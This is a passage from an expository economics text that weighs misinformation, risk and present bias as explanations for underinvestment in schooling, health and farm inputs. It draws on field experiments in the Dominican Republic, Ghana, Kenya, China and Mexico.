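As a rough guess, wrong beliefs may account for about a quarter of the shortfall in schooling. Using only the change in beliefs that the statement caused, Jensen estimates that a rise of RD$1,000 in perceived returns adds 0.63 years of school, so closing the whole gap of RD$970 would add about 0.6 years. Boys who heard no statement completed 9.75 years on average, 2.25 years short of finishing secondary school. The calculation assumes that the effect keeps growing in proportion as beliefs improve, which nobody has shown. Even so, most of the shortfall in the country with the best-known evidence for this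 explanation must have had other causes.

Jensen stresses that information could be cheap to provide, but his experiment was not especially cheap for what it achieved. J-PAL's *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education*, a summary from a research network based at MIT, calls the program very cost-effective and puts its yield at 0.23 extra years of education per $100, which works out at about $435 per extra year. Jensen cites about $3.50 per extra year for deworming in Kenya. Providing information is cheap for what it achieves only if a school can do it without sending an interviewer to see each pupil.

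### Why the poorer boys did not respond

Jensen also divided the boys by whether their household's income per person was above or below the median. Both halves learned roughly the same amount from the statement, but only the less poor half stayed in school longer.

| Effect of hearing the statement | All boys | Poorer half | Less poor half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived monthly gain, in RD$ | +367 | +344 | +386 |
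| Back in school the next year, in percentage points | +4.1 | +0.6 | +7.2 |
| Finished secondary school, in percentage points | +2.3 | −1.0 | +5.4 |
| Years of schooling over four years | +0.20 | +0.04 | +0.33 |

The poorer boys probably came to want more schooling but could not pay for it. If so, wrong beliefs and lack of money both kept boys out of school, and correcting the poorer boys' beliefs did not increase their schooling because they still lacked the money. A researcher who studied only poor boys would have wrongly concluded that beliefs don't matter.

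The evidence for this reading is weaker than its fame suggests. The poorer boys began with lower expectations, RD$231 a month compared with RD$417 for the richer boys, so the same increase left them further from the point at which staying in school seems worthwhile. Jensen replies that perceived returns predicted schooling poorly among the poorer boys, as one would expect if lack of money were the obstacle, but he can't reject the hypothesis that perceived returns predict schooling equally well in both groups. He did not design the experiment around income, which his team measured only months after the statement. The estimate for the poorer half is also imprecise. The data are compatible with an effect anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.25 years of schooling, a range that includes the average effect for all boys.

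The split also doesn't show which aspect of poverty is responsible. A poor family may lack the cash for fees and need the boy's wages, but it also has less to fall back on if his schooling doesn't raise his earnings.

### Where facts raised schooling elsewhere

In a 2008 working paper, the economist Trang Nguyen reported a similar experiment in Madagascar. She gave the statistics to parents, not pupils, and found that after a few months they had raised children's test scores by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The gain was 0.37 among families who had underestimated the returns to schooling, which supports the idea that the statistics worked by correcting beliefs. Attendance rose by 3.5 percentage points. At some schools, Nguyen also invited educated local people to tell their stories. Statistics alone generally did better than these role models or the two combined, so the benefit probably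 didn't come just from an outsider's encouragement.

Governments have since tried to pass on the same kind of facts by video. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Information Provision on Human Capital Accumulation and Child Labor* reports that a government video series in Peru appeared to reduce dropout. Urban pupils who saw the videos gave estimates of the returns to university that were 8% higher, and closer to the true figure, than the estimates of those who had not. The videos had no significant effects in rural areas.

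A larger trial in the Dominican Republic tests more directly why information works. J-PAL's *Learning the Value of Education in the Dominican Republic* describes how James Berry, Lucas Coffman and their coauthors divided 600 schools into three groups in 2015. One group saw four videos about characters weighing up their future education, the second saw the same videos with detailed wage statistics, and the third saw nothing. Preliminary results pointed to lower dropout among eighth graders who saw the videos. Comparing the first two groups is more valuable than comparing either with the third, because it can separate the effect of the statistics from that of an encouraging story.

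More than 80% of the pupils in this trial planned to go to college, compared with 13% of Jensen's sample in 2001. Yet only about half of the country's eighth-grade graduates reach the end of secondary school. The pupils in the trial were ambitious, although the boys still underestimated what graduates earn.

### When beliefs are already right

Information about the returns to schooling can't correct people's beliefs if those beliefs are already accurate. American studies generally find that high school seniors and college students have a fairly good idea of what college pays. These students have guidance counselors and published wage data, and they are older when they decide than Dominican boys in eighth grade.

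Trials in rich countries have mostly had small effects, as one would then expect. For *Post-secondary Education and Information on Labor Market Prospects* (2020), Sari Pekkala Kerr, Tuomas Pekkarinen and colleagues told final-year students at 97 Finnish high schools about the jobs and earnings that followed from different courses of study. A third of the students reported changing their beliefs. The least informed also changed their applications, but they were too few to affect average applications or enrollment.

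Underinvestment may still exist in countries like these. Jensen cites work by Philip Oreopoulos, who found that teenagers in the United States, Britain and Canada leave school earlier than is in their own long-run interest, perhaps because they ignore or heavily discount the returns. If they know the returns and still leave, ignorance can't be the reason, and present bias becomes a more likely explanation.

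Families in poorer countries can also be well informed, at least about pay. Berry and Coffman (2012), in *Belief Formation in the Returns to Schooling*, surveyed parents in 402 households in the Indian district of Ajmer, in Rajasthan. For every level of schooling, the parents' average estimate of a man's wage was within 14% of the actual figure. But they underestimated the chance that he would have work at all, especially for the most educated men. A man's expected earnings are his wage multiplied by his chance of working, so underestimating either one lowers the perceived return. Compared with a national survey, the parents' answers implied expected earnings about 18% too low for men with ten or twelve years of schooling.

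These are preliminary results from a survey, not a trial, and some parents may have included women when estimating how many people worked. Still, these parents would have learned little from a list of average wages like Jensen's, so a useful message would have been about jobs instead.

These beliefs are difficult to measure. Nikolov and Jimi (2020), in *What Factors Drive Individual Misperceptions of the Returns to Schooling in Tanzania?*, asked heads of household in Dar es Salaam what men with different levels of schooling earn. The answers were 74% too low for men with primary school and 79% too low for men with secondary school. Their abstract describes this as underestimating the returns by those amounts, but an error in the level of earnings differs from an error in the return. A family that underestimates both wages by the same proportion still estimates the percentage gain correctly,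 because it also underestimates the wage a child gives up by staying in school.

The two errors in Tanzania are close but not equal. If four years of secondary school raised pay by 46%, as the measured return of about 10% a year implies, these families would perceive a gain of about 18%, which is still a serious underestimate. But the question asked what men earn in a "typical" month, and a few high earners in the city pull the average well above what most people make. Some respondents may have known what a typical man earns and looked wrong only because Nikolov and Jimi compared their answers with a mean.

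### When the average is not one's own

A pupil can also believe the average return and reasonably decide that it doesn't apply to her. Those who currently finish school may be the ones who gain most from it, in which case the next pupil persuaded to stay would gain less than the average. Jensen points out that this isn't inevitable, since a bright child in a remote village may have missed school only because there wasn't one nearby. He also argues that such differences can't explain why the boys in his study were so pessimistic, because boys who rightly expect more than the average should offset those who rightly expect less.

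A study in China is a good test of whether facts help pupils who have reason to doubt that the average applies to them. Loyalka, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Can information and counseling help students from poor rural areas*, worked with 131 junior high schools and more than 12,000 seventh graders in poor counties of two provinces. In one group of schools, teachers gave a 45-minute lesson on average wages and the cost of each kind of further schooling. In a second group, teachers gave that lesson and three others on careers, personal interests and how to get into high school. A third group had no special lessons.

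The lesson on wages and costs had no significant effect on dropout, mathematics scores or plans to attend high school by the end of the school year. The four lessons together raised dropout by 1.7 percentage points, an increase of about a quarter. Loyalka and colleagues suggest that pupils learned how hard it was to get into an academic high school and that some decided to stop trying. The average pupil's mathematics score barely improved over the year, so pupils had some reason to doubt that more of the same schooling would earn them the average graduate's wage.

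Chinese pupils also started with different beliefs from Dominican boys. The median Chinese pupil thought that an academic high school graduate earned 2,000 yuan a month, twice as much as someone who stopped after junior high. Loyalka and colleagues treat the wide spread of answers as a sign of poor information, but answers can vary widely without being too low on average. Learning the truth should encourage the pessimists and discourage the optimists, so the effects could cancel out. That can't be the whole explanation, because the lesson had no significant effect even on pupils who underestimated the wages of vocational graduates or overestimated vocational school fees.

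The study does not report whether the lesson changed anyone's beliefs about wages. The result could mean that pupils ignored the figures, or that they believed them but could not act on them. The trial followed pupils for only five months after the lessons, long enough to detect a change in plans. But only 7% of pupils in the comparison schools dropped out that year, so there was little room for the dropout rate to fall.

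A more recent Chinese experiment also found that students may care more about their chances of success than about average pay. Peng, Li and Ye (2026), in *Information and Preference Updates in High-Stakes Academic Choices*, gave 2,714 rural high school students facts about admission chances, the difficulty of different subjects or labor-market returns. Information about difficulty changed their preferences most, raising the share who switched track by 6.1 percentage points, mainly away from hard science subjects. It may well have improved the students' decisions by steering some of them away from an investment.

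In Ghana, accurate information about pay might have done the same. The scholarship students there had expected their earnings to rise far more than even the women's did. Anyone who expects information to increase schooling assumes that people underestimate the returns, but sometimes they overestimate them.

### When something else stands in the way

A pupil who believes the facts and applies them to herself may still be unable to act on them, most obviously for lack of money. About 40% of the Chinese pupils who planned to go straight to work, or who had no plan, gave financial difficulty as the reason. Loyalka and colleagues also cite a trial in which vouchers for high school tuition raised enrollment among poor rural students by about 9 percentage points, so some pupils in such areas would go if they could afford it.

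The economist Roland Fryer sent pupils in Oklahoma City daily text messages about the link between education and later life. In *Information and Student Achievement* (2013), he reports that the messages changed what pupils believed and that pupils said they were working harder, but their attendance, behavior and test scores didn't change. Money was probably not the main obstacle. Fryer's preferred explanation is that pupils didn't know how to turn effort into better results, which information about returns doesn't teach.

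Ciro Avitabile and Rafael de Hoyos found a mixture of the two outcomes in Mexico, where they told tenth graders about the returns to further schooling and about a source of financial aid for university. In *The Heterogeneous effect of information on student performance*, they report that test scores were higher three years later but the share of pupils who reached the final-year exam on time had not changed. Scores improved more among girls and among pupils from better-off homes. Information had also helped the poorest pupils least in the Dominican Republic.

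A true and relevant fact can also shift someone's beliefs too little to change their decision. In the worked example from the first section, the misinformed person thought schooling would pay 22, needed to believe it would pay more than 25, and would have received 30. If she closes a third of the gap between her estimate and the true return, roughly as the boys in Jensen's study did, her estimate rises to 24.7 and she still turns schooling down. Her mistaken belief is still the only thing stopping her, but a researcher who looked at enrollment would see no effect from the information.

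### Facts about health

In health, people have even less chance to learn the returns for themselves. A family that uses a bed net and escapes malaria can't tell whether it would have fallen ill without one. Arsenic in drinking water is harder still to notice, because it has no taste and takes years to cause harm.

In Bangladesh, millions of households draw water from shallow wells, and a well contaminated with arsenic may be a short walk from a safe one. Malgosia Madajewicz, Alexander Pfaff and colleagues (2007), in *Can Information Alone Change Behavior?*, tested wells and told each household whether its own was safe. Learning that it was unsafe raised the probability of switching wells within a year by 37 percentage points. Arsenic levels were not randomly assigned, but they were unrelated to household characteristics, so households with safe wells make a reasonable comparison group.

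The families who changed wells spent about fifteen times as long fetching water as before. They accepted a daily nuisance in return for better health years later, a trade that a strongly present-biased person would keep putting off. They also needed little cash, because switching mostly took time. With neither present bias nor lack of cash much of an obstacle, information had a large effect. It also mattered that the information was about each household's own well, because people can learn about the danger of arsenic from general publicity, but not which well to use.

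Pascaline Dupas found a similar advantage for specific facts in western Kenya, where the official HIV curriculum urged pupils to abstain from sex until marriage. In *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (2011), she reports that training teachers to deliver this curriculum had no effect on teenage pregnancy, which she used as an objective sign of unprotected sex. At some schools, pupils instead heard how infection rates differed by age and sex. Older men, who often give money or gifts to teenage girlfriends, are much more likely to carry the virus than teenage boys. This information reduced teenage pregnancy by 28%, and the girls' own accounts suggested they had shifted from older partners toward boys their own age.

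The girls already knew that HIV was dangerous, but they learned that one available choice was much riskier than another. They could act on that without giving up relationships altogether. Telling them only to abstain gave them no new information about returns and required a much harder change.

Health education had no measurable effect on behavior in a Kenyan program that gave schoolchildren deworming pills and taught them to wash their hands, wear shoes and stay out of infested fresh water. *The Illusion of Sustainability* (Kremer and Miguel 2007) compared pupils in program schools with pupils elsewhere. Those who had the lessons were no cleaner, no more likely to wear shoes and no less likely to go into the water. The pills may have made precautions seem less necessary, so this isn't a pure test of information. But the advice was also hard to follow for a child who had no shoes or needed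 to go to the lake.

People can also overestimate a health risk, and correcting them then reduces prevention. Jensen mentions a study by the economist Kip Viscusi, which found that people overstated the risk of lung cancer from smoking and smoked less as a result. Teaching them the exact odds might lead some of them to smoke more.

### What an information experiment cannot show

If boys stay in school longer after an interviewer tells them how much it pays, the figures may not be the reason. A boy may have started thinking about a decision he had been drifting into, or concluded that an educated stranger wanted him to stay. Jensen addressed part of this problem by asking every boy about earnings, including those who weren't told the figures. He also checked enrollment at thirty other schools where nobody had interviewed the boys beforehand. These boys were about as likely to return as interviewed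 boys who hadn't heard the figures, so being asked about earnings made no clear difference.

Jensen acknowledges that he can't rule out the remaining possibility, that interviewers encouraged boys while reading out the statement. As a partial test, he looks only at boys whose perceived gain rose by less than RD$1,000, and finds that the statement had little effect on their schooling. If encouragement had caused the increase in schooling, it should have helped these boys too. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that this group responded less than the full sample. The comparison is also no longer a clean experiment, because the statement itself influenced which boys ended up in the group.

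The statement may also have worked through risk, by making boys surer of their estimates without raising them. Jensen did not ask the boys how certain they were, so he can't separate this effect from that of a change in perceived returns.

There is a further problem in using these experiments to judge how much beliefs matter. Balla-Elliott (2025), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, shows that standard estimates give the most weight to the people whose beliefs change most. Write τᵢ for the effect on person *i*'s behavior of a one-unit rise in her belief, and Δᵢ for how much the information changes that belief. When everyone's belief moves in the same direction, a simple version of the usual estimate is

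(sum of τᵢΔᵢ) / (sum of Δᵢ),

which equals the average of τᵢ only if the two are unrelated. They often are related, because people for whom a belief matters a great deal have good reason to look into it before any researcher arrives.

Suppose that half the pupils in a school have thought hard about their future. Each extra RD$100 of perceived return makes them 4 percentage points more likely to stay in school, but new information raises their perceived return by only RD$100. For the other half, each extra RD$100 adds only 1 point, and the information raises their perceived return by RD$300. On average, enrollment rises by 3.5 points and the perceived return by RD$200, so the usual estimate is 1.75 points per RD$100, while the true average effect is 2.5. Balla-Elliott reanalyzed six recent information experiments, on subjects from the choice of college major to housing, and found that the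 average effect of beliefs was larger than the usual estimate in five of them, and more than twice as large in two of those five.

So beliefs can matter a lot to behavior even when an information experiment has a small effect. But this correction gives only limited support to the view that people underinvest because they misjudge the returns. In the example, the pupils who respond most strongly to their beliefs had the least to learn. Their beliefs were already close to the truth, so ignorance isn't what keeps them out of school.

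Jensen also measured only the years of school that the boys completed, not what they later earned. He notes that their eventual return depends on a labor market that nobody can forecast. If a government persuaded a whole generation to stay in school, the larger supply of graduates could reduce the return it had advertised. Jensen adds that younger pupils who saw older ones stay in school and gain little would have good reason to stop believing the figures.

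## The view that risk deters investment

A pupil can know the average return to schooling, be able to pay the fees, and still have good reason not to enrol. The average includes people for whom schooling didn't pay, and she may be one of them. For a poor family, losing a given sum hurts more than gaining it helps, because the family would have to spend less on food and rent.

Suppose a family needs 40 for food, and its satisfaction is the logarithm of whatever it has beyond that. It can make an investment that is equally likely to lose 50 or to succeed. The gain that makes this worthwhile depends heavily on what the family starts with:

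| Family's resources | Smallest gain that makes up for an equal chance of losing 50 | Average profit at that gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 125 |
| 200 | 73 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 1 |

The poorest family turns down an even chance of gaining 250 or losing 50, although the average profit is 100. The richest family accepts almost any bet of this size with a positive average profit. All three families have the same formula for satisfaction, so the poorest family's caution comes from its circumstances rather than its temperament.

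### How risk differs from ignorance and lack of cash

Unlike misinformed families, families deterred by risk know the odds, so hearing the average return would teach them nothing. Their problem differs from a lack of cash mainly in timing, since they could pay today but fear having nothing left if the investment fails.

People's own explanations of why they don't invest are a poor guide to the cause. A woman who keeps a goat to sell in a bad year, and so won't sell it to pay school fees, may well say that she can't afford the fees. Before a large experiment in northern Ghana, farmers most often blamed a lack of capital for spending so little on their land, but the results pointed mainly to risk.

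### Cash and rainfall insurance in northern Ghana

Farming in northern Ghana depends almost entirely on rain. A drought could wipe out a typical harvest of $950, more than the average household's livestock and stored grain were worth. In earlier field trials there, spending an extra $60 an acre on fertilizer brought in $215 of extra crops, yet the median farmer used no chemicals. Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014), in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, tested whether a shortage of money or fear of a failed harvest was the reason.

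In 2009 the researchers randomly divided 502 maize-farming households into four groups. One group of 117 got cash, 135 got free rainfall insurance, 95 got both and 155 got neither. The cash was $85 an acre, about $420 per farmer, and farmers could spend it as they liked. The insurance paid out if a nearby rain gauge recorded too many dry or wet days in a month. It was worth $47 an acre on average and could pay up to about $145, roughly the value of a lost crop. In 2010 they gave cash to a new group and sold insurance at randomly chosen prices.

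Their model predicts how each gift should affect spending on inputs that pay off in good years:

| What farmers lack | Cash | Free insurance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no change | no change | no change |
| Credit | rises | falls | rises |
| Insurance | rises slightly or not at all | rises | rises |
| Credit and insurance | rises | falls | rises |

Free insurance could reduce investment by farmers who can't borrow. A farmer who is short of money today gets none from the insurance until later, and the promise of that later money makes her less willing to give up more now for the future. In the earlier model of schooling without credit, a guaranteed 40 later would cut the poorest family's spending on schooling from 20 to about 15.

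The results for both years together, with effects in bold where chance is an unlikely explanation, were as follows (dollar amounts adjust for local prices):

| | Average without either | Effect of insurance only | Effect of cash only | Effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total farm spending | $2,058 | **+$266** | +$2 | **+$338** |
| Acres cultivated | 5.9 | **+1.0** | +0.1 | **+1.3** |
| Fertilizer and other chemicals | $158 | **+$38** | **+$56** | **+$104** |
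| Value of harvest | $1,177 | +$104 | +$65 | **+$234** |

Karlan and colleagues conclude that risk held farmers back more than credit did, because insured farmers found the money to spend more without receiving any up front. Some payouts arrived during the 2009 season, but insured farmers had decided to plant more land before any payout was possible. They also took more risks with the weather, giving a larger share of their land to maize, which needs rain, and earning less from drought-resistant fruit such as mangoes.

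The evidence that cash did little is weaker. The true effect of cash alone on total spending could be anywhere from a fall of about $290 to a rise of about $290, a range that includes the estimated effect of insurance. Also, more than a third of insured farmers' extra spending was the estimated value of their families' own labor, which takes no cash. Still, insured farmers spent about $63 more on chemicals and on preparing the land, mostly by renting tractors, so they had at least some money available.

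The experiment gives good evidence that risk deterred spending, but it does not show that these farmers had been underinvesting. Among insured farmers, with or without the cash, the estimated value of the harvest rose by less than spending did. Among farmers given only cash, it rose by more than spending, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a profit. Profits are hard to measure here because they depend on the value assigned to family labor and on the weather in just two seasons.

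Credit also affects how much risk deters investment, because a farmer who could borrow after a drought and repay in better years would have less to fear from one. Karlan and colleagues infer from the strong response to insurance that farmers expect to be unable to borrow or draw on savings when a drought comes. On this reading, farmers have enough money to plant but worry about running short of it later.

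### Why an education is harder to insure

The Ghanaian results make it plausible that some families who could pay for school don't, because they need to keep the money as a reserve. Insuring schooling is much harder than insuring against poor rainfall, which works because a farmer can't influence a rain gauge. A company that promised to top up the pay of unsuccessful graduates would attract pupils who expected to earn little, and would give them less reason to look for work. It could tie payments to average graduate pay instead, but that wouldn't help someone who did badly in a good year. A family also can't easily limit the risk by starting small, as a farmer can by trying fertilizer on one acre, because a few months of secondary school may not reveal what the pupil would earn with a diploma.

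Harvest insurance could still protect schooling indirectly if it kept families from withdrawing a child after a drought. In the Ghana experiment, insurance alone had no detectable effect on school spending, but this was a weak test because no drought occurred during the study.

Schooling may also reduce risk. Attanasio and Kaufmann (2014), in *Education choices and returns to schooling*, used a 2005 survey of poor urban families in Mexico. The young people estimated their chance of having a job at 25 with each level of education, the least and most they might earn, and the chance of earning more than the midpoint. The researchers used these answers to calculate how uncertain each person was about their own earnings. This is a better measure of risk than how much earnings vary between workers, because a pupil may already know some of the reasons for those differences.

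Among those who had just finished junior high school, the averages were:

| Highest level completed | Uncertainty about earnings (standard deviation of log earnings), boys / girls | Expected chance of working at 25, boys / girls |
|---|---|---|
| Junior high school | 0.077 / 0.076 | 50% / 48% |
| Senior high school | 0.067 / 0.063 | 68% / 66% |
| College | 0.054 / 0.055 | 83% / 83% |

They expected more schooling to make their pay steadier and a job much more likely. Fear of unemployment should therefore encourage a cautious pupil to stay in school. (An uncertainty of 0.077 means that pay would typically differ from their forecast by only about 8%. This is surprisingly little, partly because the calculation assumes that middling outcomes are the most likely.)

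Attanasio and Kaufmann find that expected returns and perceived risk both help predict who enrolls, and that mothers' perceptions of risk matter especially. Boys' own expectations predict whether they enter college but not senior high school. Girls' own expectations predict neither, but their mothers' expectations predict the girls' choices particularly well. If mothers make the decision, an experiment that informs only pupils may not change the beliefs that affect enrollment.

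Who answered the survey could have biased these findings, because mothers answered only when the child was out and no family gave both views. The researchers corrected for this by using the timing of interviews, since children were more likely to be home on weekends and holidays. The survey also took place two or three months after enrollment, so people might have adjusted their answers to justify their choices. But checks against younger pupils who had not yet decided suggest this doesn't explain the main results.

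Risk doesn't seem to explain the whole gap in college attendance between rich and poor. In *Understanding the income gradient in college attendance in Mexico*, Kaufmann (2014) finds that poor people need higher expected returns before they will go to college. Pessimism about returns therefore can't be the only thing keeping them away, but either lack of cash or fear of loss could produce this pattern. In an earlier working paper, Kaufmann reports that perceived risk matters, but that neither lower expected returns nor higher risk is enough to explain the gap by itself.

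The Mexican questions also leave out the large risk of not finishing, because respondents are told to assume they will complete each level. In the Ghanaian scholarship trial, a quarter of the boys and about a third of the girls did not finish senior high school, even though someone else was paying. A family that pays its own fees may lose that money and get no diploma.

In the worked example, income is 100 in each period and schooling costs 20. Suppose finishing school pays 60, dropping out pays nothing, and a pupil has a 45% chance of finishing. The average payoff is 27. She would enroll for a certain 27, but she refuses this gamble. If she could pay in two installments, so that dropping out halfway cost her only 10, she would enroll. Dropout risk therefore deters people most when they must pay a large part of the cost before finding out whether they can manage the work. A scholarship removes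 much of this risk as well as the need for cash, since the student doesn't have to repay it if she fails.

### A new health product as a gamble

A bed net that is certain to work reduces risk. Suppose a family with 100 has a one-in-four chance of an illness that costs 50. A net that prevented the illness would save the family 12.5 on average, but a family with logarithmic utility would pay almost 16 for it. Risk aversion should therefore make people more willing to buy prevention they trust. It can deter them only if they doubt the product, because they could then pay for the net and still fall ill, which is the worst outcome.

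Letting people try a product cheaply can settle such doubts. In *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, Dupas (2014) offered 1,120 households in western Kenya a new long-lasting bed net in 2007, at random prices from zero to $3.80, or about two days' farm wages. Almost every household offered a free net took it, but only 7% of those offered the highest price bought one. A year later, all households in four of the six study areas could buy another net for $2.30. About 21% of those first offered a net for 75 cents or less bought one, compared with about 14% of those first offered a higher price.

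This difference could just about be due to chance. But many households in the second group already had one of the new nets and needed another less, which makes the difference more impressive. Nine in ten buyers of the first net thought it better than their previous nets, and the share who mentioned its health benefits rose from 26% after two months to 40% after a year. Dupas estimates that experience with the net raised demand as much as a 30% price cut would have, assuming that a second net is worth 85% as much as the first. If it were worth just as much, the estimated effect of learning would be much smaller.

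The experiment supports the idea that people were unsure about the nets, but it doesn't show that fear of a bad outcome deterred them. In Dupas's model, households consider only how good they expect the net to be on average, and trying it raises that expectation. A household that had underestimated the net would behave the same way, so the result fits wrong beliefs at least as well as it fits risk.

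Uncertainty can also be a reason to buy. Suppose a product costs 2 and has a one-in-four chance of working, in which case each purchase is worth 6. Buying it once loses 0.5 on average. But a buyer who finds that it works can buy it again and gain 4, which adds 1 to the average value of the first purchase and makes it worthwhile. Someone who considers only the first purchase won't buy. Dupas notes that learning has no such value if people expect the later price to be either zero or more than they can afford. Learning probably mattered little in her experiment, because households didn't know that a second offer was coming.

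A poor household may see the value of learning whether something works and still be unable to bear a failed trial. Paying for the first attempt then helps in a way that information does not. Researchers in Bangladesh, for example, covered the bus fare for a first season of work in the city. But people who try a product can also learn that it is worse than they hoped. Chlorinated water tastes unpleasant, and a bottle of disinfectant runs out in about a month, before a family can tell whether it has prevented illness. Dupas suggests that parents in Kenya learned from free deworming that the private costs exceeded the private benefits, which would help explain why so few paid once the program introduced a fee.

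### Why so few farmers buy insurance

If risk is a major obstacle to investment, farmers should be eager to buy insurance. In Ghana, 40 to 50% of farmers bought it at a price equal to the average payout, but only 10 to 20% did at the estimated commercial price in 2010. The next year, 40% bought a commercial policy at full price, but only about 5% bought its successor.

One explanation is basis risk, the risk that the payout won't match the loss. A rain gauge several miles away can record normal rain while a farmer's field dries out. Only 51% of insured farmers within ten miles of their gauge thought its rainfall was similar to their own, and only 39% of those farther away did.

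Basis risk can make insurance dangerous for the people who most fear a loss. Suppose a farmer earns 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and one year in four is bad. Full insurance costs 15 and pays 60. If it pays in every bad year, she has 85 whatever happens, and she buys it. Suppose instead that it misses half the bad years and pays out in equally many good years. The price still equals the average payout, but she could lose her harvest, get no payout and be left with 25. If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her income, she prefers no insurance to this policy, although she would buy half as much coverage. Farmers in Ghana who paid for insurance covered a little over 60% of their land on average.

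This also helps explain why free insurance could change farmers' behavior even though so few would pay full price for it. If a free policy fails to pay out, the farmer is no worse off than without it.

Distrust has the same effect as basis risk, because a farmer whose insurer breaks its promise bears the loss and has also lost the premium. Karlan and colleagues found that at one subsidized price, 78% of farmers in the cash-grant group bought insurance, compared with 70% of the others. Wealthier farmers were no more likely to buy, so the grant may have worked by building trust. Farmers who had been insured the year before but got no payout were 17 or 18 percentage points less likely to buy than those who hadn't been insured. This is a serious problem for insurance against rare disasters, which pays nothing in most years. Some farmers also seem to have expected last year's weather to repeat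 itself, although rainfall in the region shows no such pattern.

Some farmers may already have a form of insurance, because they can default on their loans after a drought. Karlan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which adding rainfall insurance to a loan made farmers less interested in the loan. The researchers who ran that study suspected that borrowers were counting on being able to default.

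Premiums also fall due before the season, when farmers may be short of money. A typical household in the Ghana study had about $430 of grain just after the harvest and none before the next one. Any payout comes later, so a farmer may want insurance but be unable to pay for it. Karlan and colleagues doubt that this was the main problem in Ghana, because demand didn't rise with wealth and farmers with free insurance found money for their fields. But they cite another study in which purchases rose by 40 percentage points when farmers received a survey payment equal to the premium. In Kenya, demand rose sharply when farmers could pay at harvest.

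## The case for present bias

A farmer who buys insurance only when she can pay at harvest may have no money earlier in the season, or she may be putting off a payment she intends to make. Economists who favor present bias as the explanation look for people who plan to invest, can afford it, know it is worthwhile and still put it off. The other three explanations do not easily account for this pattern. Someone who underrates the return or fears the risk has no reason to plan the investment, and someone short of cash would plan it only if she expected money that then failed to arrive.

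Economists disagree about how common present bias is. Bai, Handel and colleagues (2017) note in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health* that Kremer and Glennerster found considerable support for it in their survey of health in poor countries, while Dupas and Miguel called the evidence inconclusive in theirs.

### Knowing that you will change your mind

The present-biased person in the worked example (β = 0.7) agrees to enroll one period before the fee is due, then backs out when she has to pay it. Suppose that, while she still wants to enroll, she can sign an agreement to pay a fine if she doesn't. Whether she signs, and how large a fine she accepts, depends on what she expects her β to be when the fee is due.

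| The β she expects to have | Smallest whole-number fine she thinks she needs | What she does when the fee falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (sophisticated) | 4 | enrolls, so never pays the fine |
| 0.8 (partially naive) | 2 | refuses, and pays the fine |
| 1 (naive) | none | refuses |

The sophisticated person signs because she forecasts her own behavior correctly. The naive person doesn't sign because she sees nothing to guard against, and someone with no present bias doesn't sign because the fine could only cost her money. The partially naive person fares worst in this example. She knows she has a problem and pays to solve it, but she buys too little commitment and ends up with neither the schooling nor the money.

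### Fertilizer after the harvest

Maize farmers in western Kenya have grain to sell just after the harvest, but they don't need fertilizer until the next crop, months later. In *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2009) drew on earlier trials on farmers' own land, where half a teaspoon of fertilizer per plant, applied after the maize had come up, cost about $40 an acre and added about $54 to the value of the harvest. That is a return of 36% in a few months. Yet only 29% of the farmers in their sample had used fertilizer in either of the previous two seasons.

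When interviewers asked farmers why they didn't use fertilizer, 79% said they didn't have enough money and only 9% said it was unprofitable. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a shortage of cash fully explains this. Shops sell fertilizer by the kilogram, so a farmer could start with a little and reinvest the proceeds, and even poor farmers have some money at harvest. Fertilizer also wasn't new to the area, and farmers can avoid much of the risk by waiting until the seeds have germinated before applying it. Yet many farmers who planned to use fertilizer didn't. Among those who had taken part in a demonstration program, 97.7% said they would use it the following season, but only 36.8% did.

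Duflo and colleagues start their proposed explanation with a small inconvenience to farmers, who have to walk to a market center, typically half an hour each way, and decide what to buy. In their model, some farmers are patient in one period and impatient in the next, and while patient they overestimate their chance of staying patient.

Suppose fertilizer costs 10 and adds 16 to the next harvest, and the trip to buy it is a nuisance as bad as losing 1. At harvest the farmer feels patient, with β = 0.9. Buying at once is worth −10 − 1 + 0.9 × 16 = 3.4 to her. Setting the 10 aside and buying later seems worth −10 + 0.9 × (16 − 1) = 3.5, because a future trip bothers her less than a trip today, so she waits. By the time the crop needs fertilizer she feels impatient, with β = 0.5. Buying is now worth −10 − 1 + 0.5 × 16 = −3, and she spends the money on something else.

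At harvest, any discount above 0.1 would have persuaded her to buy immediately. Later in the season, she needs a discount of more than 3, and free delivery isn't enough.

Duflo and colleagues tested this prediction with a charity that local farmers knew well. Just after the harvest, a field officer visited some farmers and offered free delivery of fertilizer at the normal price if they paid on the spot, in cash or maize. A second group was offered free delivery two to four months later, and a third was offered free delivery and half price at that later time. The harvest offer raised fertilizer use by 46 to 60%, more than either later offer did. Yet free delivery saved the average buyer only about 13 cents' worth of time, or a tenth of what she spent.

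Before the harvest, a separate group of farmers chose when the officer should come. A patient farmer would ask for a late visit, since she could put her money to use in the meantime. A completely naive farmer would do the same, because she expects to be patient later. But many farmers chose an early visit, which makes sense if they suspected they would spend the money before a late one. The model fits the results best if 71% of farmers are sometimes present-biased, 16% are always patient and 13% are always impatient.

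The early and late offers are not perfectly comparable, because many farmers had already planted by the late visits and could use only one of the two kinds of fertilizer that season. Duflo and colleagues also admit that farmers' stated plans deserve limited weight, and this seems especially true when farmers are talking to the people who ran the demonstration.

A modified version of the cash explanation also fits well. A farmer with nowhere safe to keep money, or with relatives who ask for it, has good reason to turn cash into fertilizer at harvest and to request an early visit, even if she is patient. Mistaken beliefs are also harder to dismiss as an explanation than they first appear. The government recommended hybrid seed with fertilizer at two stages, and on real farms that package had low or negative returns. A second half-teaspoon per plant lost more than half its cost. Farmers who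 had followed official advice might reasonably have concluded that fertilizer didn't pay. But it is hard to see why free delivery would have changed their minds.

### Who is present-biased in Odisha

The trial of bed nets on credit in Orissa (now Odisha) also produced data on what people believed and how they chose between payments at different dates. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2025) uses data from 566 of the households to estimate how many people were present-biased and how many of those knew it.

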